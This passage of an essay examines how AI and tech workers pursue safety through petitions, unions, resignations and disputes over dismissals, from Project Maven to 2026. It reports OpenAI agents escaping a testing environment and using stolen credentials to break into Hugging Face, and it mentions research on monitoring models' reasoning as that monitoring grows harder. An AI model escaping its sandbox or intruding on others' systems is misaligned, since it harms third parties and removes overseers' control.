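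Concessions a company makes after an incident can also be temporary. The invented example about launch gates assumed that such a rule would last a year. Facebook's worldwide change lasted two and a half years, and ended when the political pressure on the company reversed. Twitter's change was probably safer from reversal because users liked it. An engineer could likewise look for a benefit of her fix that colleagues or customers would miss. For example, call centre staff who spend less time correcting the assistant's mistakes might defend the Spanish tests after people have forgotten the newspaper story.

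### Proposals that left no record

These cases became public because journalists investigated OpenAI after users came to harm, somebody leaked Facebook's memos, and Twitter and Google chose to publish their staff's work. All four are large companies that reporters watch closely. At a twelve-person start-up, an engineer may mention a problem and fix it the same afternoon, without writing a memo that anyone could leak.

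Successful fixes that drew little attention are especially likely to be missing from the record. If OpenAI had listened to its testers, HH would have been one of many rejected versions of a model, and few people outside the company would have heard of it. The engineer who found the fault in the crane simulation is known only because researchers happened to interview him. Proposals that failed before anyone wrote them down are missing too, including those that engineers dropped after seeing a colleague's idea go badly.

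These gaps can make incidents look more important than they are. Suppose companies adopt 35 safety proposals, 30 in ordinary months and five after a public failure. Journalists hear about one of the 30 and four of the five. In the published record, 80% of successful proposals would follow a failure, when the true share was 14%. The numbers are invented, but the bias is probably real, because failures often attract journalists.

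A company could correct for this by recording every proposed safety change, its estimated cost and what happened to it, then checking a random sample a year later. An engineer can keep a smaller record for her own team in its bug tracker. Her colleagues could then see how many of her suggestions they had accepted without a crisis, and how many they had rejected and later needed.

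## Petitions, walkouts and other collective action

An engineer whose manager keeps turning down her suggestions can ask colleagues to make them with her. Managers find forty people harder to ignore or dismiss than one. Technology workers have tried this often since about 2016, but mostly over what products their companies sell and to whom, and much less over how their companies test those products.

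### How researchers collected the cases

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) reviewed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers and judged that they had won some notable successes. He discussed only a few cases of employees organising against their employers, all well known.

Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan built a more systematic archive of collective action, which they describe in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2024). They searched a news database for articles about the computing industry in which a word such as "petition" or "strike" appeared within 25 words of one such as "employee". By the end of 2020 the archive had more than 300 actions, 25 of which involved AI. In *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (2022), Boag, Suresh and colleagues sorted the archive's entries tagged "ethics" into 150 actions. Of these, 73 were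 letters or petitions and only 11 were protest strikes.

The archive includes only actions that a news outlet reported, usually in English. Seven American companies account for 58% of the entries up to 2020. As with technical fixes, requests that managers quietly granted or ignored are mostly missing. The archive also lists single actions rather than whole campaigns, so researchers can't use it to calculate a success rate. The three studies don't confirm one another, because two use the same archive and all three discuss the same Google protest.

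Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's list of 25 actions still shows what people asked for. Nineteen of the actions included an open letter, and ten opposed particular contracts. Engineers mostly objected to how somebody would use their work. None of the 25 involved engineers telling their own employer that a product wasn't reliable enough to release, which is what the insurance engineer wants to say. This may be partly because Nedzhvetskaya and Tan were more interested in social harms than technical failures. Companies may also fix many such faults before anyone thinks of a petition.

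### Why a company might give in

Belfield explains the successes through bargaining power, the ability to harm the other side if it refuses to agree while avoiding harm oneself. AI specialists had a lot of it because they were in short supply. He quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, saying in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because they can choose where to work. Companies that sell to the public also worry more about bad publicity than those with a few large clients. But few technology workers belonged to unions, and many had signed nondisclosure agreements.

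Belfield warned that this power would shrink if universities trained specialists faster than companies wanted them. He didn't discuss the possibility that AI would do the specialists' work. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Such a company could probably survive a strike by most of its programmers for longer than it could have in 2018. The few people who direct its most important research may have become harder to replace, so bargaining power may have both shrunk and become concentrated in fewer people.

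Boag and colleagues borrow their theory from Jane McAlevey, a labour organiser, who held that "high concession costs require high power." A vocal minority can win concessions that are easy for the company to make, but harder ones require most of the workforce and a believable threat to strike. Strikes also hurt a software company more slowly than a delivery company, because software keeps running when nobody is fixing bugs. Engineers' main threat is that they will leave, or that good candidates will stop applying.

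Boag and colleagues found that some campaigns in 2017 and 2018 won with the support of only 1–3% of staff. Companies then learned that they could wait out the bad publicity from an open letter if staff had nothing else planned.

A small group can still have a lot of power if the company can't work around it. McAlevey's example is a pork factory where the workers who unloaded the pigs could stop the production line and block a motorway with waiting lorries. At the insurance company, the two people who run the release system may have more influence than thirty petition signers from other departments.

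McAlevey also advised organisers to test their support privately before showing it to management. The insurance engineer could ask each of her twenty teammates to add one Spanish question to a shared file. If only three do, she has learned that a petition would embarrass her. She could also find out whom colleagues ask for help when they don't understand a task, since that person's support will probably persuade more of them than hers will.

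### Project Maven

The best-known success began in March 2018, when it became public that Google was helping the Pentagon use machine learning to analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. Employees wrote a petition asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About 4,000 people signed it, roughly one in twenty staff. In April, executives debated some of the employees who had written the petition in front of the company, but this didn't calm the staff.

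Nine engineers in Google's cloud division then refused to build an "air gap", which would have kept government data on physically separate machines. Google needed the air gap to compete for secret military work. Boag and colleagues cite reporting that the feature wasn't technically difficult, so Google could have given the job to others. But the nine were influential, and the company didn't want to alienate them or be seen going around them.

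In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. In October it withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it lacked some of the required security certifications.

Maven was worth only $9 million, but many people saw it as a trial run for much larger contracts, so Google was giving up more than that. On McAlevey's theory, a petition signed by one employee in twenty shouldn't have been enough to win this. The nine engineers' refusal probably helped, as did the novelty of the protest, since nobody in management knew in 2018 how far it would go.

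The principles were narrower than employees had asked for, because they left Google free to do other military work. In 2022 the company won a share of the cloud contract that replaced JEDI. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, including Palantir, so the campaign changed Google's practice much more than the military's.

In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles. Hassabis, who had once credited researchers with a great deal of power, was one of the two executives who announced the revised principles. The pledge had lasted six years and eight months, a long time for a voluntary rule in this industry. But it depended on managers believing that breaking it would have bad consequences for them, and by 2025 they evidently no longer believed that.

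### Israeli contracts at Google and Microsoft

Google's managers had already shown that they feared protests much less than before. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Some employees objected that the Israeli military could use the services against Palestinians. In April 2024, after years of letters and smaller protests, Google staff held sit-ins at offices in New York and California, and one group occupied the office of the head of Google's cloud business. Google kept the contract and dismissed 28 people within days. The organisers put the eventual total at about 50.

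Microsoft also fired protesters but later made a partial concession. Staff campaigning against its work for the Israeli military interrupted company events, and in August 2025 some of them entered the office of Brad Smith, the company's president. Microsoft fired several of those involved. The same month, the *Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft investigated, and in September it withdrew some cloud storage and AI services from the unit but continued its other work with Israel.

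It is hard to know how much the protesters contributed to this. Smith credited the *Guardian*'s reporting, and the dismissals suggest that the sit-in itself didn't persuade anybody, though the earlier protests may have made journalists more interested in the subject and executives more nervous about it. The reason Microsoft could act when it did seems clearer. Its terms of service already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so the company could present the withdrawal as enforcing a rule against one customer, without conceding that it should stop working with a government.

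The Microsoft case also shows that collective action can hurt some participants more than others. The people who lost their jobs had done the most to draw attention to the contract, and they did not get their jobs back when the company partly conceded. The law protects some joint action by employees, but much less reliably when they protest about customers rather than their own working conditions.

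### The threat to leave OpenAI

The most powerful collective action at an AI company was over its leadership rather than a product. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought him back. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal, and most of the board left.

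The petition had almost none of the usual weaknesses. Nine in ten employees signed, so the company could not replace them. Microsoft had offered to hire them all, so they had little to lose by leaving. They made one demand, which the board could meet in an afternoon, and everyone would know whether it had. It is an unusually strong example of employees backing a demand with a believable threat to leave.

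The staff also had strong financial reasons to sign. OpenAI was arranging a sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the shares would have been worth much less if the company collapsed. Some probably signed because they admired Altman, and others because everyone around them was signing.

This case shows that AI staff can overrule the people formally in charge of a company. It doesn't show that they would do so for safety, since demanding that a profitable model be delayed would go against their financial interests. The board they forced out also had a legal duty to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its investors' returns. Whether or not the board was right to dismiss Altman, employees used their leverage to weaken one of the few bodies that could have stopped a launch.

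### Letters during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of its models, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own companies' leaders to insist on the same limits.

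The letter addressed a problem that a petition at one company can't solve. If Anthropic refused and a competitor agreed, the Pentagon would still get what it wanted and Anthropic would just lose the business. Staff at several companies could in principle prevent this by making sure that any company that agreed would be worse off for it.

The signatories had only partial success. The government moved to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement contained similar limits, and it tightened the wording on surveillance a few days later. By then the company faced criticism from customers and the press as well as its own staff, so the change can't be credited to the letter alone. The signatories also hadn't said what they would do if their leaders ignored them, and Boag and colleagues had warned that companies have learned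 since 2018 to discount petitions with no stated consequence.

### Single contracts and core products

A common view is that employees can stop a company from taking on one objectionable contract but can't change the product it depends on for revenue. Belfield offers a theoretical reason to expect this. He describes military AI as having three "veto players": the government, the company's managers and its employees. If a new project needs all three to cooperate, any one of them can block it. But managers can block a change to an existing product by doing nothing.

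| Campaign | Staff who took part | Main cost of agreeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge against a Muslim registry, 2016 | 2,843 across the industry | Almost none | Several companies promised not to build one |
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000, and nine who refused work | Small contract, larger ones later | Not renewed, but weapons pledge dropped in 2025 |
| Amazon's sale of face recognition to police, 2018 | About 500 | Police customers | No change until 2020, then suspended |
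| GitHub's contract with US immigration enforcement, 2019 | Hundreds | Small contract, government relations | Refused |
| OpenAI's chief executive, 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 | Board members' positions | Won in days |
| Google's Project Nimbus, 2024 | Dozens at the sit-ins | Share of $1.2 billion | Refused |
| Microsoft's Israeli military work, 2025 | A small group | Services to one unit | Partly granted |
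| Military limits at Google and OpenAI, 2026 | Hundreds | Pentagon business | OpenAI signed a deal, then tightened it |

Employees could not easily get contracts cancelled. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, refused to drop its contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), although its chief executive had said the money didn't matter to the company and more than 700 outside developers had supported the staff. Microsoft likewise kept a $479 million army contract that employees opposed in 2019. A company that cancels one government contract may worry about losing others, or about having to defend every customer that somebody dislikes. These concerns go beyond the value of the contract itself, and may explain why even small contracts can be so hard to get cancelled.

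Several of the successes also had help from outside. Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling face recognition to police in June 2018. It did so two years later, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, and Boag and colleagues say a solution was ready by then because of years of research and campaigning. The pledge against a registry of Muslims came just after Donald Trump's first election. It succeeded quickly, but nobody was offering the companies money to build one, so the promise cost them very little.

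There have been too few attempts to change a core product for a fair comparison. The nearest case on Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's list is the protest over Timnit Gebru's removal from Google in December 2020, after she submitted a paper criticising the kind of language model that its search business relied on. Nearly 2,700 people, some from outside the company, signed a letter demanding accountability. Google didn't reinstate her. But most of the signatories were protesting about how Google had treated a researcher, so the case doesn't show how it would have responded to a request to change its models.

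Another Google case suggests that whether work is new or existing may matter more than whether it is a contract or a product. In August 2018 employees learned of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and opposed it with an open letter. Google later ended the project. Search was Google's core product, but the company had not launched Dragonfly and didn't yet depend on it. The staff were again not acting alone, since politicians and human rights groups also objected.

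If this is right, the insurance engineer's team would have a better chance of stopping the Spanish launch than of getting the company to withdraw the assistant after customers had started using it. Permanent tests in every language would be harder still to secure, because managers would have to keep them going. Two of the employees who circulated the Dragonfly letter made a similar point when they called protests against one project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

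### Unions

A union could in principle make a company's promise part of an agreement that the company could not change without renegotiating. In 2021 the staff of Glitch, a small software company, signed what Boag and colleagues describe as the first collective agreement for software engineers. It concentrated on basic labour rights and left wages alone. The union's supporters also hoped to hold companies accountable for the products they build.

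Twelve unions of technology workers formed that year, a record for the industry, according to OnLabor's *Tech Worker Activism Presents Opportunities for Building Worker Power* (2022). The share of tech workers in unions was still below the American average of about 10%. One of the twelve was the Alphabet Workers Union, which is open to both Google's employees and its contractors. It campaigns on their behalf but does not negotiate a contract for Google's engineers as a whole, so managers can choose whether to listen to it.

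Efforts to unionise the people who build the most capable models have been rare. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly over Google's decision to drop its weapons pledge and its Israeli contracts. These are unusual reasons to join a union, and high pay may make it harder to recruit colleagues who don't object to military work.

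People who label data and moderate content for AI companies have organised more often about their own conditions. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found that these workers usually protested because an AI system was harming them directly, for example by setting their pay. Engineers could learn about a product's failures from these workers, and a joint campaign would be larger. But the two groups may want different things, because a contractor who earns a few dollars an hour has more urgent concerns than how a product is tested before launch.

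Union organisers also face opposition from paid consultants. In 2019 Google hired IRI Consultants, a firm that advertised its success in helping employers avoid unions. An engineer who wants a union mainly to improve safety will probably spend a long time on pay, grievances and recruitment before the union has enough members to bargain about testing.

### Pacing the Frontier

The largest recent petition by AI staff, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was not addressed to their employers. Employees of several leading companies published the short statement on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They said that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They added that society might need more time, but that no company or country wanted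 to slow down alone, and nobody had the technical or political means to slow everyone down together.

The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause but wanted to have the option later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

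The statement had 1,134 signatories when *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported its launch. The number soon rose to 1,171 and reached 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and many ordinary researchers and engineers.

OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement. Altman also said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, Axios reported. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

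OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, but this does not show that their employees have power over them. That would take a case in which a company did something it would otherwise have refused to do, and neither company refused anything here. On 4 June, almost eight weeks before the statement appeared, Anthropic had publicly called for a coordinated way to pause AI development. Endorsing the statement did not require either company to delay a model or spend anything, so both could have reacted the same way even if their staff had no influence.

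Employees may have persuaded their leaders earlier, in unrecorded conversations. The signatures are more informative at companies that did not endorse the statement, since employees there couldn't be sure how managers would react. akrolsmir (2026), who saved a copy of the list on launch day, counted 267 anonymous signatories, nearly a quarter of the total. Some may value their privacy, but others may have thought that even this petition could harm their careers.

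John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company, gave a more modest reason for signing. He thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Before the statement, an engineer worried about the pace of progress might not have known that a thousand others in the industry were worried too. She can now also cite her chief scientist's signature when she asks for time to test a model, which may help her more than the statement's request to Washington.

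Schulman added that he wanted companies to start designing the means of coordination themselves, before the government got involved. His comment points to a weakness in the statement. The signatories were right to call the problem collective, since a company that stops training better models while its rivals continue may well lose its position. But that doesn't excuse a company from taking steps it can manage alone, such as testing its assistant in Spanish. An employer can endorse an industry-wide petition and still turn down a much smaller request from its own staff.

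Others objected to the request itself. Some argued that slowing down would help China, although the signatories had asked for an international effort partly to avoid this. Nolan called the wording careful and slightly vague, and the request did not specify who would decide when to slow down or how anyone would check. Critics also suspected the companies' motives, since rules that only rich laboratories can follow would protect them from competitors. Four days earlier, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had signed an Nvidia-led letter supporting freely downloadable models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Anyone can copy such models, so they would be particularly hard to include in a coordinated slowdown.

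The companies' leaders supported the employees who signed the petition, and soon asked for more than they had. In September, within seven weeks of the petition, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called on the industry to slow down. President Trump rejected the idea two days later, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), Trump and his allies considered the warnings exaggerated or self-serving, and Congress was too divided to act.

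## Resignations and dismissals over AI safety

Jasmine Wang of OpenAI came up with the key word in the title of the petition *Pacing the Frontier*. About two months after the petition appeared, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They say they lost their jobs for putting safety first, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. All three had safety jobs, which gave them more licence to raise problems than most engineers have.

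### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

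The incident led OpenAI to ask California in August to strengthen SB 53, a safety law it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 12 September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access to the company, much like an employee's.

Korbak was METR's technical contact during the inquiry, and Balesni also worked on the inquiry. Both studied whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Those checks had become harder with OpenAI's Astra models, and Korbak was looking for the cause. Balesni was trying to get several companies to promise not to build models whose reasoning nobody could follow. Wang helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments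 that a system is safe enough to use.

### The dismissals

The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. Korbak later said that OpenAI's head of safety had told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in which they answered the allegations they had heard.

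Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation, and he tried to follow them as they were at the time.

Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access to help with recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

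Balesni had shared material with people outside OpenAI as part of his work on the joint promises. He says he removed sensitive details first, kept his managers informed and discussed the work with board members and senior executives.

The three also denied being the source of a September article in *The Information* about a supposed new model design that would be harder to monitor. They said the leak had damaged their attempts to get companies to agree on limits.

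OpenAI replied the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported that the company also said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had disclosed, and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. In the same statement, OpenAI praised their contributions and their willingness to challenge ideas. The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

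OpenAI had good reasons to be strict about sharing information. Details of a break-in can help the next attacker, and an executive's inbox may contain other employees' private information. The company may also have legal reasons for not publishing what it found about named people.

### What the two sides agree on

Nobody disputes that Korbak dealt with METR, that Balesni shared material outside the company, or that Wang opened an email she wasn't meant to read. The disagreement is over whether any of this broke the rules, whether the three did anything more, and whether their conduct was the real reason for the dismissals.

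Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a rule and still lose her job mainly because managers already found her troublesome. To check this, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who had handled information in similar ways but had not pressed the company on safety. Only OpenAI has those records. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. They also decide what it learns from their personnel files.

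Little seems to have come out since then to settle the dispute. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats sent Altman a letter asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's "model pause" in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. The letter may have helped, but Altman had promised the assessors access before the dismissals.

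### Fear among the people who stayed

The letter's main warning was that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Wang said the message to staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

This kind of fear, often called a chilling effect, can arise without a bad motive. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, an employee who talks to METR every week doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong, so she may say less to be safe. Wang's public warning could frighten her too, even if Wang is mistaken about OpenAI's reasons. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations, which would help regardless of which side is right.

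Most evidence that staff at AI companies are discouraged from publishing research on AI risks is testimony from people who left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, described a chilling effect on staff trying to publish research on the risks of very powerful AI. He thought the communications and lobbying departments had gained too much influence over what was appropriate to publish. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's "AGI readiness" team, left that October and complained of similar limits, according to Fortune (2024). These accounts agree, but people who found the publication rules reasonable had less reason to leave and describe them.

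To test whether a dismissal makes staff afraid to raise safety concerns, a company could count the concerns they raised in the months before and after it. If the number fell much more in teams that work with outside evaluators than in other teams, fear would be a likely explanation.

Before the three lost their jobs, AI companies had dismissed other safety and ethics staff over alleged mishandling of information. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner later said he had only shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive. When Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, it said she had moved confidential files out of the company.

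Companies may use rules on sharing information as a pretext for removing critics. But safety staff also collect evidence of failures and discuss it with outsiders, so they probably have more chances to break such rules than other employees. In either case, the insurance engineer has a reason to get written permission before she shows test conversations to anyone outside the company, even a friend who could check her Spanish.

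### Timnit Gebru and Google

Timnit Gebru, who led Google's ethical AI team with Mitchell, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. She had written it with several others about the risks of large language models, including their energy use, the prejudice in their training data and how easily fluent text misleads people. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She set conditions, including an explanation of how the company had reviewed the paper, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, and cited an email in which she had criticised the company to colleagues. Gebru says that Google fired her.

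Colleagues protested. Google dismissed Mitchell after she searched her own emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Samy Bengio, who had managed both women, resigned in April 2021.

Google changed some of its practices within a year, mainly in how it treated researchers. In February 2021 it promised a clearer process for reviewing research and more care over sensitive departures, and in May it said it would double its AI ethics staff to 200. But it continued to develop large language models, the subject of the paper.

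Gebru lost her team and her access to Google's unpublished work but gained the freedom to publish. The paper that Google had wanted withdrawn came out in March 2021 and was widely read. A year after leaving, she founded an independent research institute. Someone whose main work is public criticism may lose relatively little by leaving.

### OpenAI's safety teams in 2024

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the Superalignment team they had led. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that in August Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of very powerful AI remained. He didn't think those who left had coordinated their departures, and described people "individually giving up".

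This estimate comes from one former employee with strong views, and it depends on whom he counted. Many of those who left continued similar work elsewhere, including Leike and John Schulman, who went to Anthropic. They could no longer test OpenAI's newest models, but they could use what they knew to make a competitor's models safer. Some who stayed moved to other teams where they could do similar research.

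OpenAI set up a safety and security committee in the same month it dissolved Superalignment. In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and it gained the authority to delay a launch. The company also stopped holding former staff to non-disparagement agreements after Kokotajlo refused to sign one and journalists reported on the practice. This policy change is probably the clearest that any departure from an AI company has produced. It happened within weeks, and OpenAI gave up very little by making it.

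Launch decisions are a harder test of whether practice has improved. In April 2025, less than a year after Leike's complaint, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' unease. This was the kind of decision Leike had complained about, though a single launch doesn't prove that nothing had improved.

### The public resignations of 2026

In February 2026 several people left AI companies within a few days. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). An OpenAI researcher resigned over the company's plans to put advertising in ChatGPT and explained her reasons in the *New York Times*, but OpenAI went ahead with the advertising.

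The same week, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica. According to a summary by KFGO, an American radio station, OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". As with the October dismissals, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is true.

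Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more attention. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that could improve itself. His posts received more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

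Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger called Coxon correct in the same reply in which he admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet (see section one). Rosenbacke and colleagues put the reply's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, whereas KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, a republished CNN report, puts it below 10%. Hubinger soon added that Anthropic's risk report gives present AI little chance of gaining that kind of power. Anthropic responded that it had always been open about the risks and that its safeguards were among the industry's strongest.

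Coxon's central warning was already public when news coverage in October called him a whistleblower. Anthropic's chief executive had been saying similar things for years. Coxon mainly added the testimony of someone who had just given up his job. On 5 October he testified at a New York City Council hearing where AI companies were also due to appear. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had invited him while the city was considering a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

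### A company with few safety staff

Shlegeris's argument about ten people on the inside implies that a departure should do the most damage at companies with few safety staff. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is a possible example. Its safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to the *Washington Post*. In January 2026 CNN reported that three people on the safety team had announced they were leaving in the weeks before a scandal in which users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and of children.

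xAI then restricted the feature, but only after regulators in several countries had intervened. It isn't clear that the three left over safety, or that they could have prevented the scandal if they had stayed. Even so, the case illustrates a difference from Anthropic, where colleagues could publicly confirm what Coxon said and carry on his cause. If the only person testing a product leaves, nobody may be left to notice that the testing has stopped.

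Reporters grouped some other xAI departures with February's safety resignations, but two of the people who left that week were co-founders who wrote friendly farewell messages. A count of people leaving AI companies can overstate how many left over safety.

### Does leaving in public move a company more than staying?

| Case | Company practice within a year | What they could no longer do | What colleagues did |
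|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, 2020 | New promises on research review, plan for more ethics staff | Shape Google's research from inside | Protested, and some resigned |
| OpenAI safety teams, 2024 | Safety committee, fewer limits on former staff | Test OpenAI's newest models | Several more left, others changed teams |
| xAI safety staff, 2025–26 | Image limits after regulators intervened | Test Grok before launch | Not known |
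| Coxon, 2026 | None traceable to him so far | Raise problems in Anthropic's training work | One senior colleague agreed in public and stayed |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 | Outside assessors, as already promised | Investigate OpenAI's incidents | Argued about it, with no known walkout |

Most of the companies' changes in these cases required little of them, or affected how they treated researchers more than what they released. Coxon's resignation seems to have had more effect on politicians. The News International credited it with bringing together three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate on one bill. A bill can force companies to change if it becomes law, but one with three supporters is far from passing.

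The effect of any one resignation is hard to isolate. Coxon posted on 8 September. By 11 September, senators from both parties were demanding information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Altman promised access for evaluators the next day. The dates alone are not enough to credit Coxon with that promise, which addressed the break-in much more directly and came from a company Coxon had already left.

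People who stayed also contributed to some of what the leavers achieved. KSL reported that Coxon's posts gained attention after Hubinger endorsed them. Readers had more reason to believe Coxon's warning once a senior person still at the company had confirmed it. Before they were dismissed, Korbak and Balesni had helped an outside organisation investigate a serious failure and publish its findings, which few people who resign can do.

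There is therefore little evidence that public exits generally change companies more than staying does. Public exits do seem to get outsiders' attention if the company is famous. Brundage expected this advantage when he left, because people often dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype. An engineer who resigned from an insurance software firm over wrong answers in Spanish would probably get a few sympathetic comments and would lose her access to the test conversations.

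### The people left behind

The claim that departures weaken the remaining staff has more support. OpenAI has dissolved at least four teams with a safety or mission role since 2024. After Superalignment, it disbanded the AGI readiness team in October 2024, when Brundage left. It disbanded the mission alignment team in early 2026 and moved its seven members elsewhere in the company, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In August 2026 it broke up its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

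Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* describes OpenAI's argument that safety work is more effective when it happens closer to model development. This is plausible, because AI ethics staff reported in earlier interviews that they had much more influence when product teams consulted them early. But a safety researcher who joins a product team may report to a manager who has to meet a launch date. She also loses the colleagues who would have backed her in an argument with that manager.

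Companies can replace people who leave, but new staff may need months to learn whom to ask and which promises the company has already made. Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025, a year after the exodus, and 394 of its employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so concern about safety hadn't disappeared there.

Safety staff may also have left because they had little influence. Kokotajlo said that people focused on the safety of very powerful AI were "increasingly marginalized", especially after the board members most concerned with it lost their seats in 2023. If he is right, the 16 who remained would have had little influence even if the other 14 had stayed. He thought he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI but regretted not leaving sooner.

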